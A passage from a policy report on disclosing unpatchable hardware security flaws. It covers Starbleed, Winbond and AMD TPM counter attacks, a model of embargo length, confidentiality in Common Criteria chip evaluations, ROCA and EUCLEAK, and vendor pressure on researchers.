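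The attack did less damage than one might expect from the number of phones affected. CERT/CC noted that an attacker needs to connect the phone to a computer while it starts, and that the attack doesn't survive a restart. axi0mX told Ars Technica that the attack also didn't get past the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor (Zeus News has the text). A thief without the owner's PIN was therefore unlikely to get much further than before. Owners could restart a phone that had been out of their sight, choose a longer passcode or eventually buy a newer model, though few would have replaced a working phone for this reason alone.

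### Starbleed

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits the customer sets up by loading a configuration file. Manufacturers of network equipment and industrial machines often encrypt the file so that competitors can't copy their design and attackers can't alter it. In April 2020 Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar, from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, announced that they could defeat this encryption on Xilinx's 7-series and Virtex-6 chips. Their paper, *The Unpatchable Silicon*, shows that an attacker can make the chip decrypt the file. The decryption circuit is part of the silicon, so an update can't correct it.

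The researchers told Xilinx about the flaw months before they published. Xilinx confirmed it and warned its customers. The company stressed that the only proven attack required close physical access to the equipment, and that someone with such access could do plenty of other harm. The researchers replied, in effect, that some products connect the chip's configuration port to a processor that is reachable over a network. Customers could check for this and block access to the port, or move to Xilinx's newer UltraScale chips, which did not have the flaw. An equipment manufacturer can make either change in its next design, but a factory with 10-year-old machines might not know which chips are in them.

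### Winbond's flash memory

Most newer Windows computers count wrong PIN guesses in a firmware TPM, a security component inside the main processor that also guards the encryption keys. The TPM has no permanent memory of its own, so it saves the count, encrypted, on a separate flash memory chip. A thief can't read the saved data, but could copy it and restore the copy after using up the allowed guesses. Newer flash chips therefore contain a counter that should only go up, so that the processor can recognise an old copy.

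*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein et al., 2026), a study from TU Berlin, describes two ways around this counter. When an attacker briefly disturbs their power supply, flash chips from Winbond, which has more than a quarter of the market, can leak the key that authenticates the counter. The other attack exploits a flaw in AMD's processors, which send the flash chip a command to raise the counter but never check that it did. Both attacks require someone to open the computer and attach a custom circuit board.

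These attacks cut the time a thief needs to try every possible four-digit Windows Hello sign-in PIN from 69 days to 40 hours. For six-digit startup PINs on BitLocker, which encrypts the computer's disk, the time falls from 19 years to 20 days.

The same team reported both flaws, but only AMD's can be fixed with firmware. Winbond learned in January 2025 that its chips were vulnerable to such power disturbances, acknowledged the report and did not follow up. In April 2026 the researchers wrote again to say that the chips also leaked the key and to explain what this meant for Windows, and in September they sent a reminder. Winbond replied that its engineers were evaluating the issue and might revise the silicon, but it gave no date. The researchers published their findings in mid-November 2026, 22 months after their first report and seven months after their second.

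AMD received its report in February 2026, with a proposed fix, and had still not given a technical assessment when the researchers finished their paper. According to unwire.hk's *BitLocker PIN 防護被破 6 位數暴力破解時間 由 19 年縮至 20 天* (2026), AMD published a security bulletin on 17 November, four days after the paper appeared, and scheduled firmware fixes for dates between that month and February 2027. Publication seems to have prompted the schedule, although AMD may already have planned to announce it in the week of the conference. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* points out that computer manufacturers are slow to pass on such fixes and reluctant to provide them at all for hardware more than a few years old, so some owners may never receive a fix even though the flaw can be patched.

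Microsoft rated the Windows Hello attack as moderate and decided it didn't need an immediate fix, but agreed to raise the recommended minimum PIN length from four digits to six. This increases the longest guessing time on the tested laptop from 40 hours to 168 days. On BitLocker, going from six digits to eight increases it from 20 days to six years. Longer PINs are free and are the best protection most owners have. An owner who knew about the attack in April could have used one for the seven months before publication.

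Replacing the hardware is much more difficult. Tom's Hardware describes a new flash chip as the only fix for the Winbond flaw, but the researchers found out by accident that replacing the chip may not be possible. When the flash chip on their Framework laptop failed, they couldn't simply solder on another, because the Intel processor accepts only a chip that holds the original secret key. Framework, which is known for repairable laptops, could offer only a new mainboard. Most owners of Intel machines would also have to open the computer to find out who made its flash chip.

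Intel computers may have a way around the flaw. Intel's processors have an older protection against restored copies that doesn't depend on the flash chip, and the researchers recommend that Intel return to it through a firmware update. Intel replied on 16 November that the study had not shown a vulnerability in Intel's components, and advised customers to ask their computer's manufacturer about updates. Intel is right about its components, and Werling and colleagues agree that Intel's part in the attack is only a weakness. But Intel can still help its customers, while Winbond, which made the flawed chip, can't do much for the chips it has already sold.

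The researchers thought that AMD's processors had a similar fallback. After the conference's final deadline, they tested two AMD desktops whose flash chips lacked the protected counter and found that the machines accepted an old copy of the data. An attacker needs only an ordinary flash programmer. The researchers told AMD in the same month that they published, so they gave the shortest notice for the easiest attack. AMD could probably have corrected the researchers' mistake at any point in the previous nine months by giving them a technical answer.

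### For and against publishing

The strongest argument against publishing an unpatchable flaw is that the harm lasts as long as the chips do. When a vendor can patch a flaw, attackers have a limited time to use it before most users install the fix. A published attack on an unpatchable flaw still works years later, and somebody usually turns it into a tool that needs no skill. Most owners can't do much with the information, because they have never heard of the flaw, can't identify the chip, or can't afford to replace the product it is in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law made much the same point about processors, and fail0verflow followed the same reasoning when it held back its earlier console flaws.

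One reason to publish a flaw is that silence often doesn't keep it secret. At least two groups found the Switch flaw independently, and Apple's own patch led axi0mX to the error in its boot ROM. If the flaw isn't published, owners keep trusting a chip that capable attackers may already have broken, and the vendor keeps selling it. Publishing also lets buyers choose another chip, even if existing owners are stuck with theirs. This especially helps large buyers who keep equipment for a long time, such as the transport operators who used MIFARE Classic, a contactless card whose encryption researchers broke in 2008.

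Secrecy also lets a vendor's assessment go unchallenged. Macronix, another maker of flash memory, confirmed to the TU Berlin team that its counter can wrap around to zero, but closed the case because it calculated that this would take about 680 years. The researchers had done it in about six weeks. Macronix's estimate assumed a minimum interval between updates, which an attacker can ignore. The researchers also considered this flaw minor, but a vendor could make the same kind of mistake about a serious one.

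One proposed compromise is to publish a warning but withhold the attack code. This works when the flaw is hard to find from a description, as side-channel flaws often are. It would have worked badly for the Switch, because anyone who knew where to look could easily find the error. Attack code also helps honest engineers. GigaDevice, a third flash manufacturer, asked the TU Berlin team for its attack settings to reproduce the results. The team published its tools and hardware designs partly to help vendors, but they will also help competent thieves.

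### How long should the embargo last?

Much of this disagreement is about how quickly attackers find the flaw themselves, how many owners act on a warning, and how much more damage attackers do once the details are public. A simple model can show how these factors fit together. The model is original to this report and its numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the rates it uses.

Suppose the finder tells the vendor about an unpatchable flaw at time zero and publishes it T years later. Owners retire the chips at a rate v before publication and at a faster rate, v + m, afterwards. "Retire" includes anything that takes a chip out of danger, such as setting a longer PIN. Attackers find the flaw independently at a rate r, so the chance that they have found it by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). Once attackers know about the flaw, each chip not yet retired causes harm h per year, whether they found the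 flaw themselves or read about it.

If there is one unit of exposed chips at the start, e^(−vt) of them remain at time t before publication. At publication e^(−vT) remain, and each stays exposed for another 1/(v + m) years on average. The total expected loss is therefore

L(T) = h ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−rt)) e^(−vt) dt + h e^(−vT) / (v + m)

The first term is the harm done in secret during the embargo, and the second is the harm after publication. Differentiating with respect to T gives

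dL/dT = h e^(−vT) [(1 − e^(−rT)) − v / (v + m)]

Inside the brackets, 1 − e^(−rT) is the cost of waiting a little longer, because attackers may already be using the flaw while owners know nothing. The fraction v/(v + m) is the benefit of waiting, because some chips will be retired in the meantime and will never face attackers who learned of the flaw from the publication. The loss is smallest when the two are equal:

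e^(−rT) = m / (v + m), so T = (1/r) ln(1 + v/m)

The derivative is negative for any shorter embargo and positive for any longer one, so this is a minimum. The finder should therefore publish as soon as the chance that attackers already have the flaw reaches v/(v + m).

Suppose v = 0.2, so a chip stays in use for five years on average, and m = 0.8, so publication cuts the average remaining life to one year. If attackers take two years on average to find the flaw, r = 0.5 and the best embargo is about 163 days. If they take six months, r = 2 and the best embargo is about 41 days. If owners barely respond to the news, so that m is only 0.1, the best embargo at r = 0.5 is about 2.2 years.

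The assumption that most favours publication is that attackers do no more harm after reading about a flaw than after finding it themselves. More people can read than can break a chip. Suppose that publication multiplies the harm per exposed chip by k. The second term of L(T) is then k times larger, and the best embargo becomes

T = −(1/r) ln(1 − kv / (v + m))

This has a solution only if k is less than 1 + m/v. If k is larger, the loss keeps falling the longer the finder waits, so it is best never to publish. The table shows the best embargo for v = 0.2, both when publication leaves the harm per chip unchanged and when publication doubles it.

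| Owners' response (m) | Rate of rediscovery (r) | Harm unchanged (k = 1) | Harm doubled (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 163 days | 373 days |
| 0.8 | 2 | 41 days | 93 days |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 years | Never publish |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 days | Never publish |

Permanent silence becomes the better choice when publication would multiply the harm fivefold if owners respond well, or increase it by half if they respond poorly. Silence can therefore be justified when owners can't protect themselves and publication makes the attack easy, and faster rediscovery alone doesn't change that. But the model assumes that the finder controls when the flaw comes out. With the Switch, other groups had the flaw and were likely to release it, so permanent silence wasn't an option.

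The formula also gives unhelpful vendors longer embargoes. A vendor that lists the affected products, offers replacements and explains how to reduce the risk raises m, which shortens its embargo, while one that does nothing gets years. A finder who sets a deadline should therefore base it on what the vendor could do with reasonable effort, whatever it plans to do.

The model leaves out several factors that would shorten the embargo. It includes no new sales, but a vendor that keeps quiet usually keeps selling, and each chip sold adds to the number exposed. It also treats publication as a single event, but a finder could warn owners first and give the details later. This might bring most of the benefit of m without much increase in k, as long as the warning doesn't reveal the flaw.

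Other omissions point towards a longer embargo. Advice and replacements take time to prepare, so publishing on day one might produce a much smaller m than publishing on day 60. Under the model, an embargo of a few days would still be best if attackers found flaws quickly enough. The model also treats all chips and all attackers as alike. A bank might replace its cards within a year while a factory keeps its machines for 20, and one skilled attacker with a single valuable target can do more damage than thousands of hobbyists.

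The rate r is probably the hardest to estimate. A finder can't observe r, because attackers who find a flaw seldom announce it, and AI tools will probably raise r more for errors in boot code than for physical weaknesses.

The model also assumes that owners want to get rid of a flawed chip, but many Switch owners wanted to keep theirs because of the flaw. Publication would make m negative for these owners, who value a hackable console more than a secure one.

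## What evaluation laboratories may not say

The people who probably know most about the weaknesses of secure chips work for evaluation laboratories, and almost everything they learn there stays between the laboratory, the vendor and the certification body. Unlike a researcher who breaks a chip bought in a shop, they can't decide when to publish what they find.

### Who pays, and who owns the findings

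BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026) shows who did what in the Common Criteria evaluation of a family of Infineon smart-card chips. Infineon developed the chips, applied for the certificate and sponsored the evaluation. TÜV Informationstechnik, a laboratory in Essen, finished testing them on 25 March 2026. BSI supervised the work and issued the certificate on 27 April.

The vendor also has a say in what the laboratory tests. According to *sec-certs* (2023), a Masaryk University study of certified products, the vendor chooses the security functions and the depth of scrutiny, usually from a ready-made profile for that type of product. Much of the evaluation then examines how the vendor develops the product, on the assumption that a sound process will most likely produce a secure product. Laboratories also attack the chips, and at the highest level, AVA_VAN.5, they have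 to consider attackers with a great deal of skill, time and equipment.

To evaluate a chip properly, the laboratory needs the vendor's secrets, including source code and circuit designs, so it signs a non-disclosure agreement. These agreements are private, so the best public guide to their contents is ISO/IEC 17025, the standard that testing laboratories must meet for accreditation. It requires a laboratory to make a legally enforceable commitment to protect all information it obtains or creates during its work. The laboratory must tell the customer in advance what it intends to make public, and must keep everything else confidential unless the customer has published it or agrees to its release.

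The standard covers information that the laboratory creates, so a flaw the laboratory discovers gets the same protection as the vendor's own designs, even if the laboratory's engineers invented the attack.

When a laboratory finds a flaw, it tells the vendor, who can correct the chip and submit it again. Or the laboratory may conclude that the attack is too difficult to matter at the level the vendor has applied for. Its reasoning goes into the evaluation technical report, which the European Union (2025) certification rules define as the document presenting the laboratory's findings, verdicts and justifications. If the vendor corrects the flaw, the certificate describes the corrected chip, and the public may never learn about the flaw. If the vendor gives up, there is no certificate and normally no public report.

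Most of this confidentiality is reasonable. Vendors would be unlikely to share their source code without it, and an evaluator who has the code can find errors that an outsider might need years to find. Keeping a flaw secret harms nobody if the vendor corrected it before selling any chips. But vendors reuse code, so an older model that people already carry may have the same flaw, and the laboratory can't warn those people or the integrators.

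### What each reader receives

The table shows the main documents from an evaluation, based on the list in the BSI report.

| Document | Contents | Usual readers |
|---|---|---|
| Full security target | What the vendor claims about the chip, and how the chip achieves it | Vendor, laboratory, certification body |
| Evaluation technical report | Findings, verdicts and reasons | Vendor, laboratory, certification body |
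| Technical report for composite evaluation | What another laboratory needs to know to evaluate a product built on the chip | The integrator's laboratory and certification body |
| Manuals and security guidelines | How to program the chip safely | Integrators, in personalised copies |
| "Lite" security target | The vendor's claims without the sensitive parts | Anyone |
| Certification report | A summary of the evaluation and its conditions | Anyone |

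An integrator that wants its own certificate, for a passport or a bank card, goes through a composite evaluation. Its laboratory relies on the existing chip certificate and doesn't repeat the chip tests. The laboratory receives the special technical report and checks that the integrator's software follows the chip vendor's guidelines. This saves a lot of work, but an error in the chip evaluation carries over to every product built on that chip.

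Only a few paragraphs of the 32-page public certification report concern testing. They list types of test and state that no attack succeeded within the limits of a "high" attack potential. They don't describe the attacks the laboratory tried, how close any came to succeeding, or what weaknesses remain. The laboratory did part of its penetration testing in Infineon's own test environment, but the report doesn't specify which part.

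Outsiders can't fill these gaps by looking up which attacks a laboratory is supposed to try, because the joint catalogue of smart-card attacks that European evaluators use is also confidential. So are the audits of the offices, factories and warehouses that handle the chips. The public report still contains useful details, such as the exact versions of the cryptographic library that the certificate covers.

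BSI also confirms the chip's resistance only on the day it issues the certificate, and advises anyone who relies on the certificate to have the chip reassessed, for example every year. Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) makes the same point about certificates under the older European arrangement. Eurosmart represents the smart-card industry, so it had no obvious reason to play down the value of a certificate.

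### Points for secrecy

Evaluators score the difficulty of each working attack they can find, and a chip passes if every score is high enough. *Guidance for smartcard evaluation*, from the Joint Interpretation Library (JIL) of the European certification bodies, lists the scoring rules, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, as a mandatory document.

Under the rules, evaluators score an attack on the time, expertise, equipment, number of chips and knowledge of the design it requires. They score each factor once for finding the attack and again for using it. For a chip to pass at AVA_VAN.5, every workable attack on it must score at least 31 points.

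An attack that needs only public knowledge earns no points. One that needs "restricted" information, such as manuals that integrators receive under a non-disclosure agreement, earns two points at each stage. Needing "sensitive" information, such as internal design documents, earns four points at the first stage and three at the second, and needing "critical" information, such as source code, earns six and five. These figures are from the 2013 edition, and later editions may differ in detail.

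Suppose an expert needs more than a month and specialised equipment to find a side-channel attack, which scores ten points for time and expertise and three for equipment. A proficient person can then carry it out in less than a day with similar equipment, which adds five points for time and expertise and four for equipment. The total is 22 points before any credit for secrecy. This score is illustrative and does not come from any laboratory.

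| What the attacker must know, at both stages | Points for secrecy | Total | Result at AVA_VAN.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | 0 | 22 | Fail |
| Restricted | 4 | 26 | Fail |
| Sensitive | 7 | 29 | Fail |
| Critical | 11 | 33 | Pass |

The leak is the same in every row, but whether the chip passes depends on how well the vendor has protected the information an attacker would need.

A fair argument for this is that an attacker without the source code needs more time, and the score is meant to measure effort. A vendor can't earn the points just by marking a document "confidential", because the evaluation also checks whether the vendor protects its secrets. This is one reason for the site audits.

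The argument against giving points for secrecy is that a design can stop being secret without any change to the chip. A former employee might leak it, a thief might copy it, or a patient researcher might work it out by measurement. The attack then loses its extra points, but the certificate stays in force until somebody reassesses it. The scoring also gives vendors a reason not to publish. A project like OpenTitan, which makes its security chip's design public, gets none of these points for the published parts, although outsiders can check them for errors.

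### Contract work and published research

The same company can be silent about one chip and very open about another, usually depending on how it obtained the chip and the information about it.

When a company tests a chip under contract, the client decides what becomes public. If the company instead buys a product in a shop and studies it on its own initiative, it has usually signed no agreement with the vendor and can publish. NinjaLab describes itself as a tester of secure chips, but for EUCLEAK it used a smart card, login keys and evaluation kits from ordinary suppliers. Three years earlier, it had published a similar attack on an NXP chip in Google's Titan login key.

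Ledger Donjon is the security research team at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. It attacks Ledger's own products and those of competitors, and publishes some of the results. In 2019, Ledger disclosed several weaknesses in wallets from its rival Trezor but withheld the details of one that Trezor couldn't patch. The team also helps other researchers. NinjaLab, for example, used the team's Scaffold circuit board to communicate with the smart card and measure it. Ledger has a commercial interest in finding flaws in a competitor's product, though this doesn't make the flaws less real.

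NCC Group's reproduction of EUCLEAK was somewhere between the two. A client had asked for it, but it started from NinjaLab's published work, so a vendor had little to keep secret. Kondziela published an account in October 2025, about a year after the request, and did not name the client.

A company that evaluates chips for vendors and also does independent research has to keep the two separate. An engineer who has seen a vendor's source code under contract can't easily prove that they didn't use it in a later discovery. The safest course is for the company to avoid independent research on its clients' chips, so the people best qualified to do that research may be the least free to do it.

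### ROCA

ROCA, an earlier flaw in Infineon's library, is the best-known case before EUCLEAK of outsiders breaking a certified product. In 2017 researchers from Masaryk University and their colleagues found that the library generated RSA encryption keys with too regular a structure. Anyone with the public half of a key could recognise the pattern and, for common key lengths, calculate the private half. The calculation takes about 97 processor-days for a 1,024-bit key and up to 141 processor-years for a 2,048-bit key.

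The attack needed no access to the chip. The flaw had been in certified products since at least 2012, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

An evaluator with the source code could presumably have seen how the library built its keys, but may not have considered it part of the job to judge whether the method was mathematically sound. BSI states in its reports, citing German law, that its certification does not rate the strength of cryptographic algorithms. In its 2026 report, BSI still lists one of Infineon's RSA key generation methods as "proprietary" and notes that the resulting keys meet the relevant standard. The ROCA keys also had the right form, but were far too easy to break.

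### EUCLEAK

EUCLEAK concerns ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the permanent private key. One step in Infineon's calculation took slightly different amounts of time depending on the secret number. Infineon had tried to protect this step by first multiplying the number by a random 32-bit value, but 32 bits was too short because a computer can try every possible value.

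At the beginning of 2022, after trying without success to attack the main part of the calculation, Roche noticed that a later step didn't always take the same time. YubiKeys don't let anyone choose or read the private key, so he studied a Feitian smart card with a similar Infineon chip, onto which he could load his own keys.

Finding the leak was much easier than exploiting it. By summer 2023 he had failed to turn it into an attack and had, in his words, "definitely" closed the project. He reopened it early in 2024 and worked out the remaining details. The attack succeeded on the Feitian card on 21 March and on a YubiKey on 5 April. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus roughly €30,000 for a better oscilloscope that he thinks he could have done without.

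On 18 April he found signs of the same leak in a newer Infineon chip. The next day NinjaLab sent a short technical description to everyone he thought should know: Infineon, Yubico, Feitian and the French and German response teams, CERT-FR and CERT-Bund. The response teams belong to ANSSI and BSI, which are also the certification bodies in their countries. This first message included a plan to publish in early September.

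| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | First notice; Yubico and CERT-FR acknowledge it the same day |
| 22–24 April | Infineon, Feitian and CERT-Bund acknowledge it; Feitian replies that it updated the card years earlier and that no current product is affected |
| 25 April | Yubico confirms that all YubiKey 5 models are affected, and that it is already replacing Infineon's library with its own |
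| 2 May | NinjaLab sends more detail at Infineon's request |
| 6 May | Yubico releases firmware with its own library |
| 30 May | NinjaLab tells Infineon that its TPMs, separate security chips for computers, also appear to be affected |
| 24 June and 18 July | Meetings with ANSSI and then BSI |
| 26 July | Infineon reports that it has a working patch |
| 27 August | NinjaLab requests a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a flaw |
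| 3 September | Publication, 137 days after the first notice |

This disclosure was well run by industry standards. Roche included the certification bodies from the first day, although the international standard on disclosure gives them no role. Everyone answered within a week, the embargo held, and nobody seems to have asked Roche to extend it.

Infineon told Roche very little in return. He twice explained why he believed other Infineon chips had the flaw, and both times Infineon "neither confirmed nor denied" it. He concluded that, without information to the contrary, he should treat every version of the library as vulnerable. Infineon may have wanted to avoid liability or to warn its own customers first, but it left Roche to estimate for himself how widespread the flaw was.

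Roche did this largely with public certification documents. He used them to work out which chips contained which version of the library, and counted 77 certification reports since 2010, plus 27 maintenance reports for smaller changes. His figure of about 80 evaluations comes from this count. His estimate that the flaw is at least 14 years old also rests on these documents, since he didn't test a chip from 2010.

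Infineon offered to send NinjaLab a TPM with the patched library to check for the leak, but NinjaLab declined. Roche thought it would be very hard to confirm what Infineon had changed without the source code, so he left the check to the evaluation laboratory, which would have the code. This was a sensible division of labour. It meant trusting the kind of evaluation that had passed the old library for 14 years, although laboratories now knew where to look for the leak.

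### After publication

Yubico published its security advisory on the same day as NinjaLab, and BSI posted a public notice in German six days later. At a conference in late March 2025, NinjaLab noted that Infineon had still made no public statement.

Some owners of identity documents were worried, because German identity cards had used Infineon chips from the affected series between 2013 and 2020. BSI told heise online that the cards were safe, because the flaw requires both an Infineon chip and Infineon's library, and German official documents don't combine the two. This is plausible, since large card manufacturers commonly write their own libraries.

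BSI's assurance applied only to documents in use in Germany. Roche found in BSI's own database that several developers of passport software use Infineon's library on Infineon chips, and newer passports can use the kind of calculation that leaks. Whether the attack works on any of them is unknown, and Roche said that a small independent company can't easily attack government documents, even as a demonstration.

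Yubico told heise online that it would decide case by case whether to replace affected YubiKeys, and the first customers to report back said it had refused to replace theirs.

Later, heise online asked BSI which other certified products had the flaw. BSI replied that it had recertified three Infineon TPM products with updated software. It said it was still analyzing other products with Infineon chips and libraries, and that this required coordination with manufacturers, laboratories and possibly others.

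The site also asked how customers would find out. According to BSI, manufacturers that use certified chips tell their own customers about updates if necessary, because the chips are parts in complex supply chains and the consumer isn't usually the chipmaker's customer. BSI had also given notice under the disclosure process of SOG-IS, the agreement under which European authorities recognise one another's high-level certificates. The spokesperson did not say who received these notices or what they contained.

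An owner at the end of this chain depends on everyone earlier in it to pass information on, and a researcher who wants to know which products are safe isn't part of it.

The TPMs were easy to deal with, since their firmware can change after sale. For the other chips, the certificates are confusing. By 24 October 2024, seven weeks after publication, NinjaLab had counted four updated certificates for Infineon chips and marked each "Vulnerable ECC Library". By March 2025 there were nine, eight from BSI and one from the Dutch scheme.

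The reason seems to be that one certificate can cover several versions of the library. The April 2026 certificate covers three versions of the part that makes ECDSA signatures. According to Roche's table, two of them have the flaw and the third is new. Another Common Criteria certificate for Infineon chips, valid until July 2030, covers three versions he lists as affected and one newer version. Roche knew of no repaired version for the chip family in older YubiKeys.

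BSI may have good reasons to keep the older versions. Products that use them are already in circulation, and their certificates may depend on the chip's. Integrators can also add their own protection. Infineon's manuals for all three versions in the 2026 certificate are dated 26 November 2025, so they may well contain new warnings. Integrators have to follow these manuals for the certificate to apply. But the public report doesn't mention EUCLEAK and describes the library as protected against side-channel attacks "irrespective of the version". To find out whether a product uses an affected version, a buyer would have to know which one it contains and check a table in Roche's conference slides.

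### Why did the evaluations pass it?

Nobody outside the process knows for certain why about 80 evaluations passed a flawed library, because the answer is in the confidential technical reports. The laboratories may have missed the flaw, it may have been outside the scope of their work, or they may have known about the leak and judged it acceptable.

The simplest explanation is that the laboratories missed the flaw. The 80 evaluations gave them far fewer than 80 chances to find it, because the certificates cover only about 19 chip models and a recertification can reuse earlier results. The chip family in the April 2026 report had already received six certificates since 2018, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, a page on the Masaryk group's website. BSI states that the seventh reused specific results from the sixth. If the first laboratory didn't examine this step closely, the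 later evaluations may not have covered it either.

It was also not an obvious place to look. Roche believes his was the first side-channel attack on this form of the algorithm, and he quotes researchers who had considered it safe. He worked on the project intermittently over more than two years. An evaluation has a budget and a deadline, and a laboratory that works mainly from a catalogue of known attacks can't be expected to invent a new one every time.

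But the laboratories had large advantages over Roche. They could read the source code, whereas he had to reconstruct it from electromagnetic measurements. A calculation whose duration depends on secret data is a well-known warning sign, and Roche could see the variation in a recording of the whole signing operation. It is hard to believe that no evaluator ever noticed it.

The scope of the evaluation explains less. The library is an optional extra, but the certificates that Roche counted cover it, and the vendor's claims include protection against side-channel attacks. BSI's refusal to rate algorithms is no explanation either, because ECDSA is sound and the fault was in Infineon's implementation. Scope can explain why an integrator's laboratory missed the flaw, since that laboratory relies on the chip's certificate.

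The remaining possibility is that evaluators saw the leak and accepted it. Common Criteria calls a weakness a "residual vulnerability" if only a stronger attacker than the certificate assumes could exploit it. The 32-bit protection shows that Infineon's engineers knew this step was sensitive and thought they had dealt with it. An evaluator who saw the uneven timing might have reasoned that the protection hid the secret number well enough. In summer 2023, even Roche had not found a way to exploit the leak.

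The points for secrecy could also have influenced such a judgement. If an evaluator thought that an attacker would need the source code, which earns six points, and a special sample of the chip with known keys, which can earn up to six more, the example attack above could rise from 22 points to as many as 34, and the chip would pass. Roche needed neither, because he worked out the algorithm by measurement and used a cheap card from an online shop as his sample with known keys.

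The document list for the 2026 evaluation also includes a confidential paper from June 2020 on how strong cryptographic methods remain after part of a key has leaked. The title suggests that European evaluators have an agreed way to decide how much leakage to tolerate, but it isn't evidence that anyone applied that method to EUCLEAK.

Most likely, some evaluators noticed the uneven timing, but none investigated it far enough to discover that it was exploitable. A laboratory that knew of the complete attack would have found it very hard to pass the chip under almost any honest reading of the rules. Concealment across so many evaluations would also have required many people to keep quiet for a long time, and there is no evidence of it.

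The evaluations still have value. When the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, proposed a new European scheme, it judged that Common Criteria had worked particularly well for chips and smart cards over two decades. Certified chips resist many attacks that defeat ordinary ones, and EUCLEAK required a specialist and months of work. But ENISA was arguing for a scheme based on Common Criteria, and it could hardly count unreported flaws.

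### What the European scheme requires

The new scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and is replacing the national schemes under SOG-IS. Vendors now have legal duties after certification as well as before it. According to the BSI report, the certificate holder must monitor the product, tell the certification body about flaws found later, and maintain procedures for handling and disclosing them. Its website must show how long it will support the product, how researchers can report a flaw, and where to find a list of publicly disclosed flaws. In BSI's example, certificates last at most five years unless the vendor renews them.

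The European Union's regulation requires a vendor that learns of a possible flaw to record it and analyse its effect on the certified product. If other certified products are built on the chip, the vendor must tell the holders of those certificates. If the flaw probably affects the chip's conformity with its certificate, the vendor must send a report to the certification body without undue delay.

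If the flaw is residual, the vendor only has to monitor it. If it isn't residual but can be repaired, the vendor proposes a repair to the certification body. If it is neither residual nor repairable, the certification body has to withdraw the certificate. This last rule should worry vendors of secure chips, because many of them can't update chips after sale.

The analysis uses the same system of attack points as the original evaluation, so a secret design can help to keep a flaw residual. Once a researcher has published the attack and the design behind it, attackers no longer need confidential information, so the score should fall and the flaw could require a repair. This gives a vendor that has told its certification body, in good faith, that a flaw is too hard to exploit one more reason to hope that nobody publishes it.

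The regulation also limits who learns the details. When the certification body informs the national authority of a flaw, it describes the flaw's effects and the planned changes, but not how to exploit it. The national authority shares what it knows with its counterparts in other countries and with ENISA. The explicit duty to publish covers only flaws that are already publicly known and repaired, which the holder of a certificate must register in a public database when the certificate is withdrawn.

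Some of these rules will take time to settle. Luxembourg's certification authority, ILNAS, for instance, issued a version of its own procedure, *Notification and management of vulnerabilities*, in April 2025. The rules may also override a vendor's ordinary disclosure policy. According to Eviden's *Product Security* page, for certified products the company must inform the certification body of a known flaw first and then agree with it on what to do. Roche identified Eviden as one of the passport-software developers that use Infineon's library.

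Under EUCC, Infineon would have had an explicit legal duty to tell certified integrators about EUCLEAK, so they wouldn't have had to depend on its goodwill or on a researcher thinking to write to them. But EUCC would not have required Infineon to answer Roche's question about which chips were affected.

The scheme also doesn't release laboratories from confidentiality, so a laboratory that finds a flaw in one chip and suspects that a competing chip has it too can't warn the other chip's maker. Its findings may help the certification body, which sees reports from several laboratories and can ask the others to check for the flaw. But the certification body has to notice the connection first, and it must protect business secrets too.

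### Tracing flaws through the certificates

Researchers can do some of this work with the public documents. The Masaryk group, which includes two of the people who found ROCA, built the sec-certs tool to collect thousands of certificates and reports, extract their contents and match them to public databases of flaws. The tool also traces which certified products refer to one another. The group used it to examine known flaws such as ROCA and to look for certification requirements associated with fewer or less severe flaws. Such a correlation can't show that a requirement made a product safer, because vendors that choose stricter requirements may be more careful anyway.

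In a later study, *Chain of Trust* (2024), the group found that at least a tenth of all certified products depend on a dozen certified components. One flaw in such a component can therefore affect a large part of the market. An authority with the confidential reports could presumably map these dependencies better, but customers and independent researchers can check only the public map.

The tool depends on what vendors and researchers have registered. sec-certs shows no related CVE entries for two Infineon chips that BSI certified in 2025. The chips may have no known flaws, but the list of matched product names is also empty for both, so the tool may have failed to find them in the database. EUCLEAK, a flaw that 80 evaluations missed, was still waiting for a CVE number when NinjaLab published its work. The eventual entry, CVE-2024-45678, lists Yubico's products as affected and mentions only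 in passing that other uses of Infineon's library may be too. A program that searches for flaws by the names of Infineon's chips could easily miss it.

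## Legal threats, bounties and other pressure on researchers

A vendor can keep an evaluation laboratory quiet by contract, but a researcher who bought the chip in a shop has usually not signed one. A vendor that wants to delay or change that researcher's paper can go to court, complain to the researcher's employer, offer money or make the work harder.

### NXP and the MIFARE Classic

In 2008 Bart Jacobs's group at Radboud University broke the encryption of the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card chip from the Dutch company NXP. According to Finextra's *Attack of the clones*, the group said it had cloned a London Oyster card and travelled free on the Underground. Dutch transport cards and passes to government buildings used the same chip.

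The group planned to present its paper in Spain that October and sent NXP a copy. NXP objected and asked a court in Arnhem to stop publication. Computable's *Krakers ov-chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008) reported that the judge temporarily barred the researchers from speaking. The university had offered to let an arbitrator settle the publication date, but Computable reported that NXP didn't accept.

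On 18 July the court refused the injunction. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* summarises the reasoning. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, so NXP had to show convincingly that a pressing social need justified a ban. The court found that the university had acted with due care and that publication would help people take measures against the flaw. It also found that any damage would come from the faulty chip, which was NXP's responsibility, not from the paper.

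NXP's complaint about time had some merit. One of its directors said the company had wanted to take extra security measures before publication to prevent large-scale cloning, according to DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). But NXP also said that some customers would need years to change their systems, so a ban that waited for all of them would have lasted years. Others were also close to the same result. Karsten Nohl, who was not in the Radboud group, had worked on breaking the algorithm the year before.

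### Volkswagen and Megamos Crypto

Many car keys contain a chip, and the engine won't start unless the car recognises it. One of the most common of these chips, Megamos Crypto, used a secret algorithm. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) described three ways to recover a chip's secret key by radio. The researchers started the work because local police told them that thieves were taking cars and nobody could explain how.

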